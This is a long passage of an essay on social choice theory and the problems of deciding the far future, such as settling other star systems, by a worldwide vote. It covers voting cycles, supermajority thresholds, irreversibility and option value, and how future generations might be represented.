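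One person among billions would almost never get the chance to change the result by voting dishonestly, but a government or church that guides millions of votes might. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, prove that for any pattern of preferences where some voting rule can satisfy their conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. Those conditions include honest voting, equal treatment and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

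### Whoever writes the question

In the three-way cycle, the person who sets the order of voting can choose the result, because whichever option is left out of the first round wins the second. With more options, that person can even lead voters to a result that they all like less than the option they started with. Suppose a fourth plan, Waste, would settle the stars now but ruin half of them, and everyone ranks it just below Settle. Starting from Settle, Groups 2 and 3 vote to move to Reserve. Groups 1 and 2 then vote to move to Wait, and Groups 1 and 3 vote to move to Waste. Each move wins two thirds of the vote, even though everyone prefers Settle to Waste.

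McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority preferences normally form cycles when options differ in several ways at once, such as the date of settlement and the share of stars left wild. Under fairly weak assumptions about preferences, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda could therefore reach virtually any outcome, including ones worse for everybody.

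The theorem shows that such a chain exists, but not that anyone could find it or persuade people to keep voting. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that a series of votes moves much more easily towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. This is reassuring about a long series of votes with many proposers, but less so about a single worldwide referendum, where a small body would draft one or two questions and voters could not make counterproposals.

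Whoever writes the ballot could influence the result even in a single vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people want to settle the stars and 40 per cent want to leave them wild. Settlement wins if those are the only two options. But if the ballot lists two rival settlement plans, which get 35 and 25 per cent, leaving the stars wild wins with 40. So a worldwide vote would still need a committee to write the question, with all the problems that committees have.

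### Would a 64 per cent threshold help?

A supermajority rule makes it harder for one option to replace another, and a high enough threshold prevents cycles. Without some limit on how preferences vary, that threshold is unanimity. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) showed that 64 per cent is enough if voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result, giving conditions under which no proposal can win 64 per cent against the mean voter's favourite option.

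To see where the number comes from, picture each person's views as a point on a map, with one direction for each issue, and suppose that people vote for the nearest option. Anyone who proposes a replacement for the average voter's favourite will win only the people on one side of a straight line. If opinions spread evenly over a triangle, no such line can put more than five ninths of them (56 per cent) on the challenger's side. With *n* issues and an even spread over any region without dents or holes, the largest possible share is

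1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ⁿ

which rises with *n* but never exceeds about 63.2 per cent. The theorem also covers uneven spreads, provided that opinion is thickest in one central area and thins out from there.

That last condition is doubtful for the far future, because people might fall into separate camps, as the three groups do. Each majority in their cycle is 66.7 per cent, so a 64 per cent rule wouldn't stop it. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe a worst case found by Joseph Greenberg, in which the threshold for *n* issues must be at least *n*/(*n* + 1). This is two thirds for two issues, three quarters for three and 91 per cent for ten.

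Crès and Ünver think the worst case is unrealistic, because ideology ties issues together. They cite research in which two dimensions explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in votes by American elected officials on most issues. But they mention France's 2005 referendum on a European constitution, where the divisions reflected attitudes to national sovereignty and religion as well as the split between left and right. Nobody knows whether opinions about digital minds or distant galaxies would line up with existing ideologies.

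Sharing out star systems looks much more like Greenberg's case. If ten equally large groups each want as much as possible, any division can lose, with 90 per cent in favour, to one that takes everything from one group and gives it to the other nine. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses such contests when one person makes all the proposals. With nine voters and a two-thirds rule, the proposer can take everything in three rounds by taking the shares of three voters each time, provided that those who lose nothing in a round vote for the proposal.

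Even where the threshold works, it guarantees only that at least one option cannot be defeated. Several options may be undefeatable, and then the result depends on which one was in place at the start. For the far future, that starting point may not be peaceful. If no settlement plan gets 64 per cent, the stars could go to whoever launches first.

### Leaving the European Union, but how?

On 23 June 2016 voters in the United Kingdom chose between remaining in the European Union and leaving it. Leave won by 51.9 per cent to 48.1, on a turnout of 72 per cent. The referendum was legally advisory, but the government had promised to carry out the result. Leave could mean anything from close economic ties with the EU to none, and the ballot gave voters no way to say which they wanted. *Britain's democratic failure*, a newspaper column in the Inquirer, argued at the time that the choice looked simple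 but nobody knew what would follow a vote to leave.

The House of Commons then had to choose a specific version. It rejected the government's withdrawal deal by 230 votes in January 2019 and by 149 in March. On 27 March members voted on eight other options, including leaving without a deal, joining a customs union with the EU and holding another referendum. They could support as many as they liked, but they rejected all eight. The customs union lost by fewer than ten votes. Another referendum received the most votes, 268, but 295 members opposed it.

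These votes show that there can be a majority for a broad direction without a majority for any particular way of following it. LSE's *Major constitutional change requires more than mere majorities* (2018), a commentary published a few months earlier, had already identified the basic problem as the lack of broad consensus for any version of Brexit. The votes don't prove that there was a majority cycle, however. Members judged each option separately, and some may have voted against an acceptable compromise because they hoped for something better. A series of head-to-head votes might have produced a winner.

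The IACL-AIDC Blog's *David Cameron's Critical Mistake* argues that a decision as big as Brexit should have needed about 60 per cent of the vote. Montenegro, for example, required 55 per cent for independence in 2006 and got 55.5. Under a 60 per cent rule Britain would have stayed in the EU, even though more people voted to leave than to remain. That would have avoided the deadlock of 2019, but it wouldn't have made the question any clearer, and if 61 per cent had voted for Leave, Parliament would still have had to work out what they meant.

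New Zealand handled a similar problem better when it reconsidered its electoral system. In an advisory vote in 1992, it asked people whether they wanted to change the system and which of four alternatives they preferred. Almost 85 per cent wanted change, and about 70 per cent chose the same alternative, a form of proportional representation. In 1993 that system, by then written out in law, won a binding vote against the existing one with 54 per cent. A worldwide vote could copy this design, but New Zealand was lucky that one alternative was so far ahead. If the four had split the vote evenly or formed a cycle, the first ballot would have given much less guidance about what to put on the second.

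### Why voters may not study the question

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it can be rational for voters to stay ignorant, because learning about an issue takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result. In a worldwide vote with five billion voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote would be about 1 in 90,000 if every other voter were equally likely to choose either side. If each were even slightly more likely to choose the same side, with a probability of 51 per cent for example, the chance would be practically zero.

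This weakens the argument from Condorcet's theorem. The more people vote, the less reason each of them has to become well informed, and people who don't study a question often rely on the same few sources, so they make the same mistakes. But Downs's argument applies mainly to voters who count only their own gain. Someone who cares about everyone might reasonably spend a weekend studying the question for a 1-in-90,000 chance of improving billions of lives, as long as the vote is close.

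Since each vote makes so little difference, people can also use theirs to signal allegiance to a social group. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a democratic process could reward this. A voter might support settling space because her party does and her friends expect it. A secret ballot makes such signaling harder to reward, but people still tell each other how they voted, and many enjoy supporting their own side even in private. If people came to associate the question with a national rivalry or a religious dispute, the vote might mostly measure the size of the two camps.

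### Counting heads without weighing stakes

Even well-informed and sincere voters can't show on an ordinary ballot how much they care. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. Suppose 60 out of 100 people find the idea of digital minds slightly distasteful and would each gain 1 point from a ban. The other 40 believe that creating happy digital minds is the best thing humanity could do, and would each lose 10 points. The ban passes by 60 votes to 40, although the gains total 60 points and the losses total 400.

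National votes can have the same effect, but people who lose in one country can sometimes move to another with different laws, while nobody can move away from a worldwide rule. The loss would be especially wasteful if both sides could have had most of what they wanted, for instance by allowing digital minds in some galaxies and not in others. A ballot whose only options are to permit them everywhere or nowhere rules out that compromise.

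Letting people score each option from 0 to 100 might not solve the problem, because the 60 could exaggerate by giving the ban 100 and its absence 0, and the ban would pass as before. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that no voting rule based on strength of preference can remove every incentive to vote dishonestly. Comparing points in the example also assumes that one person's point is worth the same as another's, which no one can check from the ballots.

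Giving each person a fixed budget of votes to spread over many questions would discourage exaggeration, because votes used on one question are no longer available for the rest. The 40 could put most of their votes into defending digital minds while the 60 saved theirs for things they cared about more. This would protect intense minorities better than a single referendum, but people would still have a reason to vote tactically by holding back votes on any question they expected to win anyway. An organiser could also exhaust a minority's budget by putting several questions that threatened it on the same ballot.

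## What is lost when a decision cannot be revisited

People call a collective decision "binding" because authorities must carry it out, because later voters will find it hard to amend, or because nobody can undo its physical effects. New Zealand's 1993 vote on its electoral system was binding only in the first sense. Voters got another chance in 2011, when about 58 per cent chose to keep the new system. The US Constitution is binding in the second sense, since a change normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, but Americans have still amended it 27 times. Sending ships towards other galaxies at close to light speed would be binding in the third sense, even if the vote behind the launch had been advisory, because no later ship could catch them.

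Soares's objection to an immediate, binding vote doesn't distinguish between a result that is legally binding, one that is hard to amend, and one that is practically irreversible. A legal duty to carry out a result does limited harm if people can vote again in twenty years. But a result that is merely hard to amend could become practically irreversible. For example, an AI-enforced constitution could last indefinitely if a dominant power stored copies of the original AGI in several places and reloaded it from time to time to check that its successors had kept the same goals, as Forethought describes.

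### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible step has a 0.6 probability of being worth +100 and is otherwise worth −100. A group can act now, or give up 5 to wait until it knows which.

- Acting now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20
- Waiting: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55

The group gains 35 by waiting, because it can drop the step if the news is bad. Economists call this kind of gain option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to irreversible environmental damage. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the delay itself lost the group up to 40, because it avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing 100.

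The information has to be good enough to change the decision, but it doesn't have to be perfect. A study that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would make waiting worth 35, which is better than acting now. If the study were right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 15, and the group should act now. An unfavourable result from this weaker study would lower the odds only to fifty-fifty, which wouldn't give the group a clear reason to stop.

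Waiting has no option value if the group can easily undo the step, because it can act at once and turn back if things go badly. Waiting also has no option value if people can learn only by trying.

### Waiting as a group

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows that the option to wait can hurt a group, even though it can't hurt a single rational person, who is free to ignore it. In the paper's model, people vote on an irreversible project that lasts for two periods. Each person knows whether the project suits them now, but not whether it will suit them later. If the group doesn't adopt the project in the first period, everyone finds out whether it suits them in the second, and they vote again.

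Fifteen people decide by simple majority whether to run a project over two periods. In each period, the project would take 78 points from everyone and give 100 to those it suits, so they would gain 22 and the rest would lose 78. Each person has an even chance of being suited in each period. If the group had to decide once for both periods, everyone would vote against the project. Even someone who gains 22 now expects to lose 28 in the second period (the average of +22 and −78), for a total of −6.

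If the group can vote again later, eight people might then impose the project on the other seven, so each person expects to lose about 8.8 points by waiting. Those whom the project suits today will vote for it immediately, since they would lose only 6 points. Half the time there are at least eight of them, and the group adopts a project that everyone would have rejected without a second vote. If the project needed ten votes, each person would expect to lose only about 1.2 points by waiting, and nobody would vote to go ahead in the first period.

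Messner and Polborn found that, in their model, the option to wait makes people worse off on average even under the best fixed voting rule, provided there are more than five voters and every level of cost is equally likely. The model assumes that voters care only about themselves, that they cannot pay each other, and that the same people return for the second vote. After a thousand-year delay, the better-informed voters would be different people, and they might want different things.

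In *Learning While Voting* (2009), the economist Bruno Strulovici studied groups that can learn about a policy only by trying it and are free to abandon it. He found that people are less willing to experiment when they share control than when they decide alone. A simplified version of his model shows why. Five people each earn 100 under the present system. A new system would pay 150 to anyone it suits and nothing to anyone else. Each person has a 40 per cent chance of being suited, and a brief trial would show each of them whether they are.

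Someone deciding only for themselves would run the trial, because they could keep the new system if it suited them and go back if it didn't. But under majority rule, if the new system suited three of the five people, they could keep it against the wishes of the other two. The group's total income would then fall from 500 to 450.

| People suited | Probability | Change in total income if the group keeps the new system |
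|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.0% | −50 |
| 4 | 7.7% | +100 |
| 5 | 1.0% | +250 |

Under majority rule, the trial would lower the group's total income by 1.3 on average, so all five would vote against holding it. If keeping the new system took four votes, the trial would raise total income by 10.2 on average, and all five would agree to it. If keeping the system took all five votes, the average gain would fall to 2.6, because one unlucky person could end a system that suited the other four. Strulovici uses "loser trap" for the danger of being stuck with a policy that hurts you, and "winner frustration" for the danger of losing one that suits you.

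As groups become very large, voters in his main model behave as if learning had no value, because each has almost no control over how the group will use what it learns. He proposes raising the threshold of votes needed to continue a policy over time, since more and more people should find that a good policy suits them. The group has to fix this timetable at the start. If voters can reset the threshold later, those who have not yet found that the policy suits them will choose a threshold that serves themselves and ignore those who have already gained.

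Laboratory evidence gives some reason for caution about such designs. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) compared simple majority rule with the theoretically best rule, which didn't allow votes partway through the trial. Groups did better under simple majority. Groups can also experiment for too long. In a version of Strulovici's model where people learn about a policy from the catastrophes it causes, those who haven't been hurt yet may continue it after it has done others too much harm to be justified.

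### When most people would gain but don't know it

Voters can also reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even if everyone is rational, is indifferent to risk and knows exactly how many people will gain.

Their argument works with 100 voters. Of these, 49 know that they will gain one point from a reform. Among the other 51, 20 will gain a point and 31 will lose one, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore expects to lose about a fifth of a point:

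(20 − 31) / 51 ≈ −0.22

All 51 vote against, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although 69 people would have gained.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will regret. In one of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 90 per cent of people expect a small gain because a fifth of the population will gain a lot, but 70 per cent end up slightly worse off. They can repeal the reform once they find out. Over time, this favours the status quo, because voters who reject a good reform don't learn who would have gained and so don't correct their mistake.

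Fernandez and Rodrik use their model to explain why businesses came to support trade reforms they had opposed. Authoritarian governments opened up the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policies. These cases fit the model but don't prove it, since business owners may have changed their minds for other reasons.

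Voters can't repeal an irreversible reform if it turns out to be bad, so the mistake of adopting a bad reform lasts, as does the mistake of rejecting a good one. A vote on whether to settle other star systems could easily have this problem, because hardly anyone could know whether their own descendants would benefit. A trial in one place could help, but only if the trial were reversible and the people in it were similar enough to everyone else.

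### How many votes an irreversible step should need

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a general method for choosing a threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what threshold a person would want before knowing which decisions the group would face. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they define external costs as the losses a person expects from others' decisions. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when everyone can block whatever would hurt them. But the time and effort spent reaching agreement rise as more people must agree. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two.

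The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* explains that everyone should want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if saving time and effort were all that mattered, according to *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

Some invented numbers show how irreversibility affects the answer. Let *n* be the number of people, out of 100, who must agree. Let the costs of reaching agreement be *n*²/100 and the external costs be *a*(100 − *n*)²/100, where *a* measures how badly a wrong decision hurts those who opposed it. The total is smallest when

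*n* = 100*a* / (1 + *a*)

When *a* = 1, the best threshold is about half. It rises to two thirds if losses are twice as bad because nobody can reverse them, and to three quarters if they are three times as bad. But the threshold should come down again if an emergency makes each month of negotiation more harmful.

The method has a serious gap for decisions about the far future, because people who don't exist yet can't veto them. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs reach zero at unanimity because everyone affected has a veto, but a decision that everyone alive supports could still do enormous harm to future people. A higher threshold protects future people only if some of those who can block the decision are willing to do so for their sake.

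Messner and Polborn model a case in which the odds of gaining are even and every level of cost is equally likely. If the group must decide now or never, simple majority is best. If it can wait, the best threshold for a large group is between 7/11 (63.6 per cent) and two thirds. Simple majority is then the worst choice, worse even than unanimity, so setting the threshold too high does less damage than setting it too low. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 per cent rule falls within the same range, but they derived it from a different problem, preventing voting cycles.

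The exact range depends on those assumptions. If people's present interests reliably predict their later ones, they learn little by waiting, and the best threshold moves back towards half. The best threshold doesn't fall even if the group might be able to cancel the project later. When the chance of being able to cancel is at most 50%, the best threshold for groups of at least 31 is between 7/11 and three quarters. But the same threshold applies to cancelling, so it makes a project harder to stop as well as harder to start.

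A voting threshold is only as secure as the rule for changing it. In California, local school bonds used to need two thirds of the vote, but a statewide majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote and lowered the threshold to 55 per cent. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this case to introduce self-stability. A voting rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough support under that rule to replace it. For example, a 60 per cent rule isn't self-stable if 65 per cent of members would prefer a 55 per cent rule.

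In Barbera and Jackson's model, people disagree about voting rules because they expect to be on different sides of later votes. Those who expect to favor change usually prefer a low threshold, and those who expect to oppose it prefer a high one. For many societies, no rule is self-stable if the same threshold applies to ordinary decisions and to changes of the rule. Barbera and Jackson call constitutions with a single threshold "dangerously simplistic". They prove that a self-stable constitution always exists if the two thresholds can differ, but a familiar combination, such as half for ordinary business and two thirds for amendments, can still fail in some societies.

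Self-stable rules needn't be good ones. If 55 out of 100 members are cautious, they can use simple majority rule to raise the threshold for all decisions, including rule changes, to 60 votes, and the other 45 will then be unable to lower it. A temporary majority could protect its favourite policies this way long after losing most of its support. For an irreversible step, people would need to choose the threshold and the rule for amending it together, preferably before they knew who would want to take it.

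### Why losers accept the result

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. He argued that losers accept defeat rather than fight it when they have a good enough chance of winning later under the same rules.

In a hypothetical case, a party has just lost the first of ten elections. Each term in power is worth 10 points, and the party has a 40 per cent chance of winning each of the other nine elections. If it accepts defeat, it can expect 0.4 × 10 × 9 = 36 points. If it rebels, it has a 30 per cent chance of taking power for all ten terms, but it loses 20 points by fighting, so it can expect only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 points and does better to accept the result. But if the first election settled who would rule for all ten terms, accepting defeat would be worth nothing, and the party would do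 better to fight.

Seven Southern states declared that they had left the Union between Abraham Lincoln's election in November 1860 and his inauguration the following March. The prospect of losing every later election alarmed many of their leaders more than losing this one. They feared that the South would become a permanent minority and that slavery would eventually end.

Goldstein and Salib say two of the main arguments for democracy are that it lowers the risk of revolution and helps correct mistakes. A single vote to settle the far future would weaken both, because the losers would have no later vote in which to reverse it. Even people who lost by a wide margin might have reason to sabotage the result if they thought it would last for a million years. People might also start fighting before the vote, since everyone could see what was at stake.

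Przeworski's argument is about why losers keep the peace, and doesn't show that they deserve another chance. Many of the secessionists' opponents had been willing to leave slavery alone where it already existed, and that compromise would have kept about four million people enslaved.

### When a decision should be final

Some decisions should be hard to reverse. The protection of basic rights is the clearest example, because a right that a majority can cancel at any time gives little security to the people who need it most. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery throughout the United States (except as a punishment for crime), and an ordinary majority could not undo it. Without that protection, former slaves would have had to worry that the next Congress might take their freedom away.

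In March 1861, hoping to avoid war, Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states where it existed. Only a few states ratified it, and four years later Congress proposed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Making a decision final protects it even when it is a terrible mistake. A partial answer is to make final only those rules that keep later choices open, such as a ban on enslaving people or on abolishing elections, and let people amend the rest. People will disagree about which rules should be final.

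Finality also helps people make promises that others can believe. In the example with 100 voters, the reform creates 69 points of gains and 31 of losses. If each of the 69 who gain paid half a point into a fund, it would hold 34.5 points, enough to compensate the 31 who lose and leave all 100 better off, and the reform should pass. But once it had passed, the 69 would be a majority and could vote to stop paying, so the 51 uncertain voters would have good reason to reject the deal unless the compensation was very hard to repeal.

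Countries have a similar problem with treaties, since each may worry that the other will break its word when circumstances change. Forethought suggests that two countries hoping to avoid war or economic conflict could agree to build all their military and law-enforcement AI systems to uphold a treaty, provided that each could inspect the other's systems well enough to check. It points out that such treaties needn't last forever. A fifty-year treaty may last long enough to prevent a war, and it lets later generations reconsider.

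In other cases, waiting is itself irreversible, because others act in the meantime and close off options. The United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy in January 1946. It had still not reached an agreement when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which ruled out any plan that depended on there being only one nuclear power.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the opportunity might disappear while the group waits, leaving it with nothing. Waiting is still better than acting now unless the chance of this is above 58 per cent. If delay might instead lead to a disaster worth −100, waiting is better only if the chance is below about 22 per cent. It is therefore often reasonable for a group to wait even when waiting is risky, but the group needs some estimate of the risk, and those who favour acting have a reason to exaggerate it.

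A supermajority rule protects whichever option counts as doing nothing. If 55 per cent of voters want a halt on AI development and starting one takes two thirds of the vote, they will not get it. If a halt is already in force and lifting it takes two thirds, the same voters will keep it. The outcome can therefore depend on which option is called the status quo, regardless of which is harder to undo. Continuing to build more powerful AI may be harder to undo than stopping. Requiring the larger majority for the less reversible option would make more sense, but voters may disagree about which option that is.

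## Speaking for people who are not yet born

Even a supermajority rule leaves future people dependent on the goodwill of voters now alive. Several countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, and some philosophers would give votes to representatives of future people. But people in the far future can't choose or dismiss their representatives as ordinary constituents can, because they don't exist yet. Today's decision may also determine who they will be.

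### Who is entitled to a say

A group can't simply vote on who may vote, because it would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. One popular answer, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out a difficulty with this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

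Suppose a town is deciding whether to dam a river. If it builds the dam, farmers downstream will lose water, so they should have had a vote. If it doesn't, nothing will happen to them, so they had no claim to one. The town can't tell whether to include the farmers until it knows the result, and the result may depend on whether it includes them. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. The same reasoning seems to apply to people who are not yet born.

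The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) reports Ludvig Beckman's objection that this principle doesn't extend to future people, because they will be able to repeal the laws they inherit and so aren't ruled by present governments. The objection is convincing for a tax, but not for a constitution that AI systems enforce forever or for spacecraft that no later craft can catch. The principle therefore gives future people the strongest claim to a say when a decision is physically irreversible.

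The all-affected principle also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries the people alive would be different individuals from those who would have been born under another policy. If humanity chose to settle the stars, a woman born in another star system in the year 3000 could hardly complain that the decision harmed her, provided her life was worth living, because she would not otherwise have existed. Schmidt and Barrett cite Torbjörn Tännsjö's work for the suggestion that this problem may exclude future people from the principle.

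Some versions of the all affected principle give each person influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, thinks this fits best if democracy is a method of aggregating interests. But it is unclear what someone has at stake in a vote that decides whether they will exist. Suppose settling the stars would lead to 90 billion future lives and leaving them unsettled would lead to 10 billion. If every possible person had a proxy who voted for the option in which they exist, settlement would win by nine to one, even if life there were barely worth living. If only people who will exist under both options had proxies, almost nobody beyond the next few generations would have one.

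A representative could avoid part of this difficulty by speaking for whoever comes to live in a given period, without asking who they will be. Similarly, a landlord can owe it to the next tenant to repair the wiring before knowing who that is. This approach works when the options differ in how well future people would live. It doesn't help decide whether there should be future people, or how many, because that depends on how to rank populations of different sizes.

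### Ten thousand to one

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that, if humanity never leaves Earth, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or about 12,500 for each person now alive. This is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. If each future person had one proxy vote, people alive today would hold 0.008 per cent of the votes. Even if a future person's vote counted for only a thousandth of a living person's, the proxies would outvote the living by more than twelve to one.

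These numbers depend heavily on the chance of extinction. At roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year, it would take about 770,000 years for 10¹⁴ people to be born. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points out that an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year would leave humanity less than a 37 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 years. With that risk and that birth rate, the expected number of future people would be about 130 billion, or 16 for each living person. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates rise to between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵ when they include even small probabilities that people will settle the stars or that future minds will be digital. Schmidt and Barrett advise strong scepticism about all such figures.

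Under any of these estimates, proxies for future people would outvote the living. But if the proxies' influence depended on the estimated number of future people, anyone who wanted to reduce it would have a reason to argue that humanity will soon die out.

A parliament could avoid this by giving the proxies a fixed share of its seats. Suppose they have 20 out of 100 and vote together. A bill they support would then need only 31 of the other 80 members, or 39 per cent, while a bill they oppose would need 51 of the 80, or 64 per cent. This would give the proxies considerable influence without letting them decide everything, but there is no principled reason to give them 20 seats rather than 5 or 50.

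### Representatives whom nobody can dismiss

Voters authorise a representative by electing her, and keep some control by threatening to elect someone else. Future people cannot elect or replace the proxies who would vote on their behalf. One proxy may sincerely believe that future people would want the galaxy settled as soon as possible, while another believes they would want most of it left wild, and only people alive today can choose between the two. In practice, whoever appoints the proxies would therefore control the extra votes, and a parliamentary majority that appointed them could use those votes to increase its own power.

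Children, like people who are not yet born, can't choose who represents them. But a court can replace a bad guardian, and the child may sue after growing up. A government could hold a proxy for future people accountable in a similar way by making part of her pension depend on the verdict of a citizens' jury thirty years later. That would discourage her from neglecting the job or selling her vote, but the jurors would still know little more than she did about how her decisions would turn out in the year 10,000.

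Choosing proxies for their expertise wouldn't settle how to represent future people. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the long-term effects of policies may be so hard to foresee that experts can predict them little better than anyone else, in which case a large and varied group might do better than a few specialists. Experts also can't establish what future people would want when the disagreement is about values.

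### Leaving something for the next group

Future people may not need representatives if enough living voters care about them. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 experiment by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, tested whether voting would be enough. Groups of five, called generations, took turns drawing from a pool of 100 units worth money. Each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Nobody earned more by taking less, because later groups could not return the favour.

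When people decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second group, only 4 were still full, and no full pool reached a fourth group. The experimenters then started another 20 pools in which each person proposed an amount and everyone in the group received the median proposal (the middle one of the five). All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

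The difference is partly arithmetic. If four people take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If each person has a 68 per cent chance of being restrained, and restrained people take exactly 10, all five will be restrained only 15 per cent of the time. Under median voting, three restrained people are enough, and 81 per cent of groups will have at least that many. People also became more restrained when they voted, probably because nobody in their own group could take advantage of them. The share who asked for 10 or less rose to 88 per cent, which would protect the pool 99 per cent of the time.

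Voting worked less well when members had to give up more to preserve the pool. Each time the experimenters lowered the safe total by 10 units, from 50 to 40 and then to 30, the chance that a group would preserve the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. Making future groups less likely had a smaller effect. Voting failed badly when it bound only three of the five members and left the other two free to take what they liked. The experimenters simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from participants' decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5 per cent survived under partial voting, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. A worldwide vote that a few powerful governments or companies could ignore would resemble partial voting.

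In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023), Balmford, Marino and Hauser repeated the experiment with 415 people and a safe total of 40. Some participants knew the safe total, and others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

| | Pools refilled, limit known | Pools refilled, limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 16.7% | 23.1% |
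| Median vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |

The researchers also applied the median rule afterwards to the choices of people who had not been voting. In simulations with a known limit, this raised the share of pools refilled from 19 to 33 per cent, while real voting raised it to 90. Most of the benefit therefore came from people choosing differently when they knew a vote would bind everyone. When the limit was uncertain, most of the benefit came from the rule itself.

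These results give some support to direct votes on the far future, but the participants had an unusually easy problem. In the later study, each could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, and all of them knew what would help the next group. Voters choosing between settling the galaxy and leaving it wild would have more at stake and would not know which choice would help later generations. A median vote also protects later people only if a majority already wants to protect them. Balmford and colleagues mention earlier research in which cooperation fell when people elected representatives to decide for them, so plans that rely on national delegates may have the same problem.

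### A seat for the imaginary future

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested an approach that might help when most people are not inclined to make sacrifices. They put students at a Japanese university into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five, to decide one after another. The first group in each chain chose whether to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group. If it took the smaller sum, the next group faced the same choice. Each group had ten minutes to agree and could see what earlier groups had done.

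In seven of the twelve chains, the experimenters told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. This person still shared in the group's money. Groups with a negotiator chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time (21 out of 35), compared with 28 per cent (7 out of 25) for groups without one. The other members of groups with a negotiator also spoke more favourably about the sustainable option. The negotiator helped most in groups where few members generally cared about other people's gains. These groups became about as likely to choose sustainably as groups in which every member cared about others' gains.

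The negotiators had no extra vote and no veto, so they succeeded by changing what the group talked about. This avoids most of the difficulties with proxy votes. But the 60 decisions came from only twelve chains, in which each group could see and imitate its predecessors, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions. Participants may also have guessed from the instructions what the experimenters hoped to see.

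Later evidence is mixed. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a random half of respondents to a Taiwanese online survey to imagine themselves as members of a future generation. This made them 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax over the alternative, though their answers were not binding. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in Bangladesh in which the technique worked in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study in which it didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. Nobody has shown that the technique can persuade a government to give up a large advantage for the sake of people living thousands of years later.

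### Four offices for future generations

Israel, Hungary, Wales and Finland have set up public bodies to look after the interests of future generations. None has had a proxy vote or a general veto over legislation.

| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Obtain information from ministries, comment on bills, take time to prepare an opinion | Lapsed in 2006, abolished in 2010 |
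| Hungary's parliamentary commissioner, from 2008 | Investigate complaints, press authorities to halt damaging projects, take part in court cases | Reduced to a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Advise and review public bodies, which must follow recommendations or explain why not | Kept its powers and has had two commissioners |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Study long-term questions and respond to the government's report on the future | Became permanent in 2000 |

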